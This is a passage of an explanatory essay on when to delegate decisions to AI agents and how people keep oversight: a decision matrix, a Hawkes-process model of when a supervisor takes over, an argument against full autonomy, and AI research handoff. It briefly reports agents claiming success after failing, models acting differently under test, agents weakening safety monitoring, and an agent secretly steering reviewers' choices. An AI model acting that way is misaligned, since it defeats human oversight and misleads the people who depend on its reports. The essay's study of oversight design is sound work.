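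The routine decisions closely match the ones with clear metrics and bounded risk that Miehling and colleagues would give to agents. The matrix also allows automation when mistakes are serious but the right answer is clear. For example, One NZ's leaders decided that an agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and used that limit to choose which conversations to automate. Every agent also has a named owner in the business who is accountable for its results.

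The matrix does not account for time pressure. Isolating a hospital server on ambiguous evidence would be a strategic decision, but the hospital's managers may have only minutes to make it. They would have to decide beforehand what the system should do, much as air-defence commanders can. The matrix also rates decisions one at a time, so it could miss a risk that builds up over thousands of routine ones.

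The evidence for the matrix is limited. MIT CISR based it on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how some large firms think about the problem, but not whether firms that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

### A model of when to take over

The matrix gives each type of decision a fixed place, but an agent can become less reliable within a day. Yan and colleagues model a project that can switch between a person working with AI help and an agent working alone. They start from the premise that one error can lead to another. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result may then mislead it further.

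They describe this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the current rate of incidents, μ is the normal rate, and φ is the extra risk that remains from an incident at time tᵢ. Suppose the normal rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 that halves every hour. Just after one incident the rate is 0.6. If another follows an hour later, the rate rises to 0.85, and after two more quiet hours it falls to about 0.29.

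The supervisor chooses what work to do, how much effort to put into checking, and how urgently to switch control. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

final quality + progress − operating and checking costs − switching costs − (η / 2) × instability

Instability measures how much the project's quality fluctuates, and η measures how much the supervisor dislikes these fluctuations. Checking takes a lot of effort, but it makes one incident less likely to lead to others. The supervisor therefore usually does best by taking over after a cluster of errors and handing control back after a quiet period.

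The researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulation. When the agent began in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When the person began in control, it scored −94.7, a small gain over the −96.0 for keeping the person in control throughout. The right amount of supervision depends heavily on the assumptions. When the agent began in control, the person was in charge for 0.9% of the time if incidents triggered few others, and for 73.6% if they triggered many.

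Yan and colleagues also checked real records for signs that errors cluster. In two collections of agents' work, models that used the history of incidents predicted later ones better than models without it, though one comparison used only 52 incidents. A hard task could also produce a cluster of errors without one causing the next, in which case better checking might not prevent the later ones.

The model assumes that the supervisor sees every incident promptly, but agents sometimes report success when they have failed. The supervisor also sets only the rate of switching, and at two switches an hour the average wait is 30 minutes. Yan and colleagues say that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include. The practical lesson is that a recent run of errors is a reason to check more, even if the current work looks fine.

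### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents with the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text for a program to display. At successively higher levels, it chooses between steps that people have written, picks tools, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

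They argue mainly that the risks grow as people give up control, because mistakes can build on one another and an agent that writes new code can get round limits its designers set. They find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and prefer systems that leave people some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

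Supporters of full autonomy reply that fully autonomous systems could correct human errors or help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even very capable AI should remain under some human control. The supporters' reply does not show that these benefits require removing the last human controls.

It is harder to say which agents the argument rules out. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which fits the description of full autonomy in the paper's table of levels. But many of them work within limits on files, networks and spending, so they don't have complete freedom. The argument is strongest against removing those limits. It is weaker as a case for requiring people to approve every action, because the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands had very little control in practice.

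The proposal by Miehling and colleagues can still hold despite this objection, because an agent can be allowed to make a local decision without being allowed to change its own limits. The false alarm of 1980 also supports keeping a separate source of evidence, which mattered as much as having a person there to look at it.

### Decisions that are not routine

AI companies also have to decide which parts of their own research to hand to agents. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of research work, review and decisions to agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the general direction and make the most important go/no-go decisions.

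The report lists decisions that companies might reserve for people. They include approving an expensive training run, greatly enlarging an experiment, releasing a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They also include pausing or delaying a model for safety reasons, and retiring or replacing one.

Few of these decisions have a clear metric. A company may not learn for months whether releasing a model was wise, and test results can be misleading if the model behaves differently when tested. The harm is also hard to limit, because a flawed model could help build its successors. Reducing oversight is especially risky because it makes later mistakes harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

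These decisions can usually wait for hours or days, so urgency isn't a reason to delegate them. The pressure to delegate them comes from competition. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, and a company that removes the wait may get ahead of its rivals.

Reserving a decision for a person helps only if the person actually makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured. They suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. US airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that its screeners check. If a company's managers approved most of the flawed proposals, the company would know that its agents were, in effect, making the decisions.
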